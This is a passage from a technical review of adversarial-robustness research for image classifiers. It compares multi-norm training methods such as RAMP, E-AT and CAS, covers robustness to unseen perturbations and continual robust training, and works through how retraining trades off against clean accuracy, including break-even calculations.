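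A layer with a cosine of 0.4 receives 20% of its clean update and 50% of its adversarial update, while a layer with a negative cosine receives none of its clean update. In ordinary ℓ∞ training of a ResNet-18, projection raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Jiang and Singh's published fine-tuning algorithm uses only logit pairing, so projection probably did not affect their fine-tuning results.

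Those results are union accuracies over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. When Jiang and Singh ran E-AT from the same starting networks, it reached 51.6% and 23.4%. The ImageNet lead depends heavily on that 23.4% baseline, since Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT with the same architecture, XCiT-S. For ResNet-50, Croce and Hein reported 21.7%, which is more than the 20.9% that Jiang and Singh obtained with RAMP. Differences in the test images or attacks may explain part of the gap between the two papers' figures.

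RAMP also takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT, because it attacks every batch under both norms. At roughly equal computation, its lead on ResNet-18 is small. Seven epochs of RAMP gave a union accuracy of 43.8%, and 15 epochs of E-AT gave 43.2%.

### How RAMP does on unseen types

ℓ2 is itself an unseen type for an ℓ∞-trained network fine-tuned on ℓ∞ and ℓ1. After E-AT fine-tuning, ResNet-18 had an ℓ2 accuracy of 68.1% at the usual limit of 0.5. This fell to 58.1% at 0.75, 49.0% at 1 and 31.5% at 1.5. At the largest limit, RAMP trained on ℓ2 attacks directly and still reached only 37.0%. Most of the decline came from the greater strength of the attack, and leaving ℓ2 out of the training accounts for perhaps 5 or 6 points of it.

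Jiang and Singh also tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against common corruptions and six attacks left out of training. The ℓ0 attack may change any nine pixels by any amount. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on | ℓ1-trained | ℓ2-trained | ℓ∞-trained | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 78.2 | 77.2 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| ℓ0 attack | 79.0 | 67.5 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
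| Fog attack | 41.4 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Snow attack | 22.9 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| Gabor attack | 40.5 | 44.1 | 53.8 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Elastic attack | 48.9 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| JPEG attack | 48.4 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Mean of the six attacks | 46.9 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Union of the six attacks | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 24.4 | 26.1 |

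Training on several norms gave a higher union accuracy on unseen attacks than training on any one of them. Mean accuracy rose modestly, but all three multi-norm networks did worse under fog than the networks trained on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ alone, and worse under ordinary corruptions than those trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone.

ℓ0 is a close relative of ℓ1, since both allow drastic changes to a few pixels, and the ℓ1-trained network leads on it by more than 11 points. The ℓ0 attack is therefore a weaker test of carry-over than fog or elastic distortion.

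Robustness to corruptions is also a poor predictor of robustness to unseen attacks. A network from earlier work that specialised in corruptions scored 91.1% on them but 0.0% under the JPEG attack.

The paper doesn't state whether fine-tuning or full training produced the networks in the table. A second comparison used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. RAMP again had the best union accuracy on unseen attacks, at 25.9%, against 20.6% for MAX and 18.8% for E-AT, while MAX did slightly better on corruptions. Neither comparison includes random sampling (SAT), so neither shows whether favoring weak types helped E-AT and MAX.

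### When new attacks arrive in sequence

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* treats each attack as unseen only for a time. A defender deploys a network trained on the attacks known at the time and, when someone publishes a new attack, has a limited period in which to adapt. During that period, the network's loss over the known attacks, including the new one, only has to meet a lenient limit. Afterwards it has to meet a stricter one. Robustness to unseen types matters because it is the network's only protection against a new attack until fine-tuning is complete.

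The method builds on a link between robustness and logits. Let $h(x)$ be the network's logits for image $x$, and let $d_1(x)$ be the furthest that attack 1 can move them, measured as a straight-line distance. If the loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit of movement, attack 1 can raise it by at most $M d_1$ above its value on the clean image. The same holds for attack 2. The losses $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ under the two attacks therefore can't be further apart than the two movements together allow:

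$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\leq\; M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\right) + D$$

$D$ allows for estimating the average from only $n$ images, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The researchers add a penalty on logit movement to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\left\|h(x') - h(x_i)\right\|_2$$

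where $C(x_i)$ is the set of images that the chosen attack may produce from $x_i$ and $m$ is the number of training images. If an attack moves the logits for "cat" and "dog" from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2, the distance is 2.24, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 adds 1.12 to the loss for that image. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES but measures a distance between logits instead of a divergence between probabilities. A network that returned the same logits for every image would have no penalty and no use, so the ordinary loss has to stay in the objective.

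The theorem gives less support for protection against unseen attacks than it appears to. Attack 2 can leave an image unchanged, so its loss is never below the clean loss, and the gap is at most $M d_1$ plus the sampling allowance. This bound doesn't depend on how far the logits move under attack 2. When attack 1 is the unseen and more damaging one, training on attack 2 therefore doesn't directly control $d_1$. The penalty helps only if a network whose logits move little under a known attack behaves the same way under an unknown one, which has to be tested by experiment.

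The main experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, first trained on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs. Three new attacks were then added one at a time, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each. The first, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly in space, the second is ℓ∞, and the third, ReColor, changes the colours. "By error" means E-AT's sampling rule applied to all the attacks known so far. Accuracies are in per cent, with unseen types in bold.

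| Training so far | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.2 | 69.7 | **2.1** | **28.4** | **44.9** |
| ℓ2, with penalty | 89.4 | 69.8 | **48.2** | **34.0** | **65.5** |
| Then StAdv alone | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | **6.1** | **42.0** |
| Then StAdv alone, with penalty | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 | **21.4** | **70.9** |
| Then ℓ2 and StAdv by error | 84.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | **14.4** | **51.1** |
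| Then ℓ2 and StAdv by error, with penalty | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | **15.4** | **63.3** |
| Then three attacks by error | 85.1 | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | **62.5** |
| Then three attacks by error, with penalty | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | **72.2** |
| Then all four by error | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 |
| Then all four by error, with penalty | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 |

StAdv was the starting network's weakest type, so a hard split with a rank cut-off of one would have trained on StAdv alone, as this run did. The run fixed the weakness to StAdv but reduced accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks, which were never used in training, from 28.4% to 6.1%. The ℓ∞ robustness had presumably come from the ℓ2 training, and it declined as the network lost the effects of that training. Keeping ℓ2 in the mixture helped, but ℓ∞ accuracy still fell by half.

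With the penalty, the network had much higher accuracy on all three unseen types before any fine-tuning. Under ReColor, the best regularised network was 20.5 points ahead of the best unregularised one before the StAdv stage and 19.8 points ahead after it. The researchers credit the later lead to the whole method, but the early lead explains it, since fine-tuning with the penalty didn't widen the gap.

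The penalty also reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by under 8 with it. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points in the initial training, but after fine-tuning, each regularised network in the table had higher clean accuracy than its unregularised counterpart.

The choice of attacks in this sequence may make the method look more effective than it is. In a separate test with 12 attacks, the researchers applied the penalty to networks trained on only one attack. For an ℓ∞-trained network, it raised accuracy by 13.2 points under StAdv and 4.8 under ReColor, but accuracy on the other nine untrained types fell by an average of 0.2 points. For an ℓ2-trained network, the gains were broader, averaging 2.4 points on the nine untrained types other than StAdv and ReColor.

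A version of the penalty that takes less compute uses random noise in place of an attack. It worked well in initial training, where uniform noise raised the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%, although its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 10 points. During fine-tuning, the same noise often lowered union accuracy over the old and new attacks. The penalty that uses an attack generally raised union accuracy, by up to 8.7 points among 144 pairs of attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

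### Which networks generalise best

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses the same perturbation type in training throughout. It combines 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three fine-tuning protocols on six small datasets, which makes 1,440 configurations. The researchers took five accuracy measurements for each, 7,200 in total.

Of the five perturbation types the paper describes as unseen, one is clean accuracy and another is ℓ∞, which every fine-tuning run used. The other three, ℓ1, ℓ2 and a set of 11 common corruptions, account for 4,320 of the measurements. The paper also counts 23 perturbation types at test time, but 12 of these are four attack algorithms for each of three norms. The four ℓ∞ entries are therefore at most new algorithms for a type used in training.

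| Choice | What did best over all five measurements |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional networks on every dataset; among small networks, hybrids of convolution and attention |
| Size | Large networks, with 80 to 90 million parameters |
| Loss | TRADES, with a lead over standard adversarial training that grew with network size |
| Pretraining | Ordinary supervised training on large image collections, given 50 epochs of fine-tuning; adversarial pretraining, given five epochs or when only the last layer changed |
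| Protocol | Updating the whole network for 50 epochs, with a top score 61% above that for five epochs |

A large ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design) fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first overall. TRADES made little difference to purely attention-based networks.

These rankings pool all five measurements, so a choice can rank highly partly because of its clean and ℓ∞ accuracy. Results on two of the datasets, Caltech101 (photographs of objects) and Land-Use (satellite images), give more direct evidence. The best configuration on each had an accuracy above 80% on all five measurements, including those for the three perturbation types left out of training. However, the ℓ1 limit was 75, compared with the 255 that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet.

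The researchers also measured how closely the five accuracies moved together across networks. The average absolute rank correlation was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. They read a high value as a sign of uniform robustness, but it could also arise because networks that are better at recognising the objects tend to do better on all five. Taking absolute values also counts a negative correlation as agreement.

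The starting network can greatly affect how well a classifier handles unseen perturbation types, so a fair test of training on weak types has to keep the starting network constant.

### A test that would isolate targeting

An improvement on unseen types after weak-type training isn't enough to show that choosing weak types was a good idea. Training on any few types might have done as much. A test that separates the two could run as follows:

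1. Sort the perturbation types into families by how they change the image, such as ℓp noise, warping, weather, colour changes, and blur with compression. Leave one whole family out of the original training, the sorting, the tuning of settings and the fine-tuning.
2. Measure the starting network's robustness profile on the remaining types, and mark the $k$ weakest.
3. Fine-tune copies of that network on the $k$ weakest types, on $k$ types drawn at random, on the $k$ strongest and on all types equally. Let one more copy continue its original training.
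4. Give every copy the same computation, counted in passes through the network. Equal epochs aren't enough, because some attacks need more steps than others.
5. Attack each finished copy afresh with the held-out family, then repeat the whole procedure with a different family left out.

The main result is the average difference in accuracy over the held-out types $H$:

$$T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\left(a_j^{\text{weak}} - a_j^{\text{random}}\right)$$

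A positive $T$ favours targeting. The copy trained on the strongest types gives a clearer comparison than one trained on randomly chosen types. If half the types count as weak, about half of a random draw will be weak too, which reduces its difference from the targeted set.

The random copies also need several draws, because a single draw may include an unusually helpful type. If results vary between draws with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way with five draws and about 0.9 with 20.

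Perturbation strength is another possible confounder. A type may be weak because its strength limit is high, and training on larger perturbations might help with any unseen type. Sorting the types at realistic strengths and calibrating the strengths only for training guards against this.

None of these four studies compares error-based sampling with random sampling on attacks left out of training. Wang and colleagues compared the two at nearly equal computation, but tested only perturbation types used in training. The work on continual robust training reports results for error-based sampling on held-out attacks, but not for a model fine-tuned on randomly sampled attacks. RAMP fixes its pair of norms in advance, and the benchmark trains on one type throughout.

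A first version would take only about 60 hours of computing time. A CAS-style fine-tuning run on a small network takes about 2,400 seconds, and the test would need 90 such runs on the same hardware, with five each for random sampling, error-based sampling and a hard split as each of six families is left out in turn.

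## What the retraining costs in clean accuracy

Most inputs to a deployed classifier are probably unperturbed, so a small drop in clean accuracy can cause more errors than a large gain on a weak perturbation type removes. Test-and-retrain usually starts from a network that has already lost clean accuracy through earlier adversarial training. If that network is the baseline, the measured drop leaves out the earlier loss.

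### Two baselines for the same network

CAS fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.90% to 85.26%. But the starting network had already gone through adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, and an ordinarily trained network of similar design is much more accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones, whose accuracies include 93.02% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 72.92% for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues used PreActResNet-18 throughout, so only the CIFAR-100 figure is for the same architecture.

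| Data set | Ordinary training | Before fine-tuning | After CAS | Change from starting network | Change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 82.9% | 85.3% | +2.4 | −7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | 48.0% | 58.5% | +10.5 | −14.4 |

Fine-tuning recovered about a quarter of the earlier loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two-fifths of it on CIFAR-100. The exact drop depends on the reference network. Croce and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.4%, which would make the drop 9.1 points.

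Gaps of this size are normal for robust models. Bunzel finds that CIFAR-10 models built to withstand ℓ∞ attacks trail ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture by a mean of 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the mean gap is 14.0 points for the ten models compared with a network of exactly the same architecture, and 17.5 for all 38. The CAS networks, fine-tuned on 21 perturbation types, therefore trail ordinary networks by about as much as models robust to a single type usually do. This comparison is rough, because many of the other models are larger and some used extra training data.

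It is unclear why clean accuracy rose during fine-tuning. Clean images had one ninth of the weight in the loss, and the networks trained for ten more epochs. The CIFAR-100 network also had room to improve, since its 48.0% was far below the 66.6% average for robust models on that data set. Continuing the original adversarial training on a copy for the same ten epochs would help separate these explanations, but the trial didn't include this comparison.

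The clean-accuracy gap between robust and ordinary training has narrowed over the years. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking average 93.65% clean accuracy, slightly above an ordinary ResNet-18. But many of the leading models are far larger than a ResNet-18, and the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

### The extra cost of favouring weak types

Clean accuracy was higher after E-AT than in the starting networks on all three data sets, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by more on the other two. Wang and colleagues say that E-AT's bias toward stronger attacks often reduces clean accuracy. Their claim makes sense as a comparison with SAT, which samples attacks at random. The table gives differences in clean accuracy in percentage points, with rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard deviations.

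| Data set | E-AT minus SAT | CAS minus SAT | CAS minus E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.06 ± 0.54 | +0.64 ± 0.55 | +1.70 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.52 ± 0.65 | +0.62 ± 0.71 | +1.14 ± 0.64 |
| SVHN | −1.26 ± 0.83 | +0.54 ± 0.88 | +1.80 ± 0.73 |

E-AT was less accurate than SAT on clean images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and probably from CIFAR-100 too. On CIFAR-10, E-AT was also less accurate under ℓp attacks.

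CAS also samples perturbation types unevenly, yet it had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods, so uneven sampling does not in itself lower clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for effects on other perturbation types, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.26% to 84.40%, about the same as SAT. Training on the types that helped with other perturbations apparently also lowered clean accuracy less. The SVHN results don't fit this explanation, since clean accuracy there rose slightly without the reward.

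### Weak attacks and weak corruptions

Retraining on a weak group made up of attacks probably lowers clean accuracy more than retraining on one made up of corruptions. Some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning without perturbed images. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, on six data sets. They tried updating every parameter, updating only the final layer, and five methods that train a small set of parameters. On five of the data sets, they measured accuracy many times during training under a weak ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 1/255.

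Clean and robust accuracy rose together at first. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in about 256 classes, robust accuracy peaked at roughly 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts general features from its pretraining and later learns fragile features that help only on clean images. This explanation is close to one side of the theoretical dispute over whether accuracy and robustness conflict.

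The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy was sharper on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech256 and on photographs of bird species and dog breeds, robust accuracy dropped steeply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. The trade-off also depended on the fine-tuning strategy. Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy for each strategy and scored it by the area under that curve. BitFit, which updates only the network's bias terms, scored 0.21 on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.12. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the three harder data sets.

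The sixth data set, DomainNet, contains the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and clip art. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the new styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the steep fall seen under attack.

However, clip art is not a corruption, and Li and colleagues leave corrupted images to future work. More direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who fine-tuned vision transformers on blur or noise and found that clean accuracy hardly changed. The network that Gulshad and Smeulders trained on four natural perturbations even gained 1.6 points on clean images. Fine-tuning on a weak group that contains only corruptions will therefore probably reduce clean accuracy very little.

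Training on corruptions alone may instead reduce robustness to attacks. If a network is already robust to ℓ∞ attacks but weak on blur, a hard split drops the ℓ∞ attacks from training, and ℓ∞ robustness may fade much as it did in Li and colleagues' networks. They tested no adversarially trained networks, so how fast this would happen is unclear. Measuring only clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss, and clean accuracy might even rise.

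### Raising the attack strength gradually

Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce clean accuracy far more when it starts from an ordinary network that must also learn a new task. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studied this with image collections such as bird species, car models and aircraft variants. The researchers first fine-tuned two ordinary transformers on ℓ∞ attacks of fixed strength. With attacks limited to 4/255, clean accuracy was at least 10 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At 8/255, it was below 5% for both networks on the aircraft images.

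The attacks delayed learning of the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch. In 50-epoch runs with attacks at 4/255, accuracy took about 10 epochs to pass 5% on Caltech256, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Networks with longer delays lost more clean accuracy by the end of training, with a correlation above 0.9.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore let the network learn the task first and strengthen the attack gradually. At epoch $t$, the attack limit is $\alpha(t)$ times its final value:

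$$\alpha(t) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

They set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. With a final limit of 4/255, training uses no attack for the first 12 epochs. The limit is about 1.3/255 at epoch 20 and reaches 4/255 at epoch 37.

| Pretrained network | Task | Clean, fixed strength | Clean, schedule | Attacked, fixed strength | Attacked, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
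| CLIP ConvNeXt | Aircraft | 3.1% | 81.7% | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Aircraft | 7.6% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| Swin | Cars | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Swin | Dogs | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Robust ConvNeXt | Aircraft | 78.3% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 49.7% |

The table's results all use a limit of 4/255. The full comparison covered six ordinary networks on five tasks. The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and lowered robust accuracy in nine of them. At 8/255, it again raised clean accuracy in all 30 and lowered robust accuracy in only three. The very large gains come from cases where training at a fixed strength had almost completely failed.

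The last row of the table is the most relevant to test-and-retrain because its network had adversarial pretraining. The schedule raised that network's clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 12.3 points. Other robust networks showed the same pattern on aircraft, with smaller robust losses of 6 to 9 points. Starting with a robust network helped more than using the schedule here. The robust ConvNeXt trained at a fixed strength matched the clean accuracy of the ordinary ConvNeXt trained with the schedule and was 24 points more accurate under attack.

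A network that retrains on its original task doesn't have to learn new classes, so much of the delay shouldn't arise. But in a variant of the schedule that resembles retraining an ordinary classifier, Ngnawé and colleagues trained without attacks and then jumped straight to full strength. Validation accuracy fell to its initial level and didn't recover unless the jump came early. Introducing a weak attack type gradually therefore seems wise if the classifier has had no adversarial training, but with a robust classifier it could waste epochs that would otherwise improve robustness.

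### Clean images in the training loss

A simpler way to protect clean accuracy is to include unperturbed images in the training. In CAS, the clean share of the loss is $1-\beta$, and Wang and colleagues tried five values on each data set. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Clean share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Weighted robust average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/17 | 85.12% | 51.81% |
| 1/9 | 85.26% | 51.79% |
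| 1/5 | 85.36% | 51.45% |
| 1/3 | 85.76% | 50.96% |
| 1/2 | 86.02% | 50.42% |

Raising the clean share from one ninth to one half increased clean accuracy by 0.76 points and reduced robust accuracy by 1.37 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.34 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.53, and on SVHN the changes were 0.17 and 0.35. Within this range, robust accuracy falls by roughly 1.5 to 2 points for each point of clean accuracy gained.

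Even when half the images are clean, most of the gap to ordinary training therefore remains. Wang and colleagues don't report a run without clean images. Results differ little between clean shares of 1/17 and 1/9, which suggests that a little clean data may be enough, or that these networks didn't need any.

### A milder attack that changes fewer pixels

An earlier method tried to avoid any loss of clean accuracy at all. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, start from an ordinary network and fine-tune it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They argue that PGD makes training unnecessarily hard because it changes every pixel by the same amount at each step, including pixels that hardly affect the prediction. Their attack moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient:

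$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}$$

If three pixel values have gradients of 6, 3 and 1, the attack gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the step. It then keeps the changes to a chosen share of the values, those with the largest gradients, and restores the rest. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues steadily lowered the attack's noise limit over 50 epochs and trained only on clean images for the last ten.

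| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.1% | 44.1% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned | 92.4% | 60.4% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.7% | 45.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 93.8% | 64.9% | 10.9% |

Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, but robustness at the usual limit of 8/255 remained very low. Hou and colleagues list standard adversarial training at 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy at that limit, so their method is mostly a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With their method, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 would remain in the non-robust group under any reasonable pass mark.

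Even the low accuracies under attack may be too high. The test attack took 20 steps, each one twentieth of the perturbation limit, so it could reach the limit from the original image only if every step went in the same direction. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 5.6% accuracy at 8/255 in this test, whereas another table in the paper lists 0.0% for an ordinary network.

The new attack itself contributed little to clean accuracy. Hou and colleagues got 91.3% clean accuracy with their attack and 90.6% with PGD of matched strength in the same fine-tuning procedure. Their main experiment, which lowered the noise limit during training and ended with clean epochs, reached 93.8%, so this schedule may account for much of the gain over 91.3%.

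The results on corruptions are more encouraging. The fine-tuned ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 75.9% under Gaussian noise and from 84.5% to 89.5% under JPEG compression, with gains of 1 to 3 points under snow, frost and two kinds of blur. Fine-tuning on mild attacks may therefore be an easy way to repair an ordinary network's weakness to noise, though it does little against strong attacks.

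### Adjusting one layer on clean images

Another approach recovers clean accuracy after the robust training has finished. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for a layer that can change without much damage to robustness, and fine-tune only that layer on clean images. They call the method RiFT. To find the layer, they calculate how much the robust loss $\mathcal{R}$ can rise when the weights of layer $i$ change by up to a tenth of their size:

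$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\| \le 0.1\|\theta_i\|} \mathcal{R}(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - \mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

The search generates adversarial images once, freezes every layer except layer $i$, and moves that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images. RiFT then fine-tunes the layer with the lowest score. It blends the old and new weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\theta_{\text{new}}$, and picks the blend that gains the most clean accuracy while preserving robustness. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 would become 0.54.

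Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised accuracy by around 1.5 points on both clean images and shifted data, such as images with fog or changed contrast, while robustness to attacks stayed the same or improved slightly. They tested three network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In a ResNet-18, fine-tuning any of the layers they plotted improved clean accuracy, but only fine-tuning the lowest-scoring layer preserved robustness. At first, clean and robust accuracy rose together, which suggests that adversarial training hadn't used all of the network's capacity.

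A gain of 1.5 points would close about a fifth of the 7.8-point gap on CIFAR-10. The theorem behind the method bounds the loss of robustness only for weight changes within the 10% limit, which the fine-tuning step doesn't enforce. The practical calculation also reuses the same adversarial images while the weights change, so it can underestimate the worst case. For both reasons, the final robustness check is essential.

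Zhu and colleagues developed RiFT for networks trained on a single attack type. After retraining on several perturbation types, its score for each layer would have to cover all of them. A layer that hardly matters for ℓ∞ attacks may matter a great deal for blur, and fine-tuning it on clean data could undo the robustness to blur gained in retraining.

Neither method has resolved the trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle, and lists approaches such as TRADES, extra unlabelled images and reweighting of training examples. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking, Bunzel finds that MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, with a gap of 4.3 points. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, which suggests that test-and-retrain could also keep the original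 classifier and combine it with the retrained one.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Whether a given loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends partly on how often the weak perturbation occurs. Suppose retraining lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises accuracy on the weak type from 20% to 60%. If a share $p$ of inputs has that perturbation and the rest are clean, overall accuracy is

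$$A_{\text{before}} = 0.95(1-p) + 0.20p, \qquad A_{\text{after}} = 0.90(1-p) + 0.60p$$

Retraining gives more correct answers when $0.40p > 0.05(1-p)$, so when $p$ is above 11.1%. At exactly that share, both networks are right on 86.7% of inputs. In general, for a clean loss $c$ and a weak-type gain $g$, the break-even share is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The break-even share also depends on the baseline. Compared with the robust starting network, the CAS network on CIFAR-10 has higher clean accuracy and higher average robust accuracy, so $c$ is negative and retraining improves overall accuracy whatever share of inputs is attacked. Compared with an ordinary network, it loses 7.8 points of clean accuracy. If that ordinary network had 0% accuracy under the attacks, the gain would be 51.8 points and the break-even share 13%. The break-even share would be higher if the ordinary network were more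 accurate under attack.

The same formula can compare two ways of fine-tuning. For the Swin network on dog breeds, the gradual schedule scored 10.8 points higher than fixed-strength training on clean images and 2.6 points lower under attack, so fixed-strength training is better only if more than 81% of inputs are attacked. For the robust ConvNeXt on aircraft, fixed-strength training is better if more than 13% are attacked.

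These calculations assume that every perturbed input has the full tested strength. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all strengths from zero to the limit. For the Swin network on dogs, the schedule was 2.6 points worse at full strength but 4.3 points better on this average. A tester who knows how strong the perturbations usually are can weight the strengths accordingly.

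Side effects on other perturbation types can also move the break-even point. Suppose a further 10% of inputs have a perturbation that the original network handled well, and retraining lowers accuracy on it by 30 points. In the example with the 5-point clean loss, the break-even share of the weak type would then rise from 11.1% to 16.7% of inputs.

The break-even share also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If an error on a perturbed input is $k$ times as harmful as one on a clean input, the share becomes $c/(c+kg)$. With $k = 10$, which might apply when a perturbed image may be an attempt to get past a security check, retraining is worthwhile once 1.2% of inputs are perturbed. If clean errors are ten times as harmful instead, the share rises to 56%. Hou and colleagues put clean accuracy first for uses where clean errors are more harmful, and give medical diagnosis as an example.

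For corruptions such as fog, past data may give a usable estimate of $p$, because fog doesn't become more common when a classifier handles it badly. An attacker can choose which inputs to perturb and will use the attack more often if it works, so a near-zero share of attacked inputs before deployment may not predict the share afterwards. An attacker who needs only one success can also keep trying different images and perturbation types, so even 60% accuracy on the repaired type may offer little protection.
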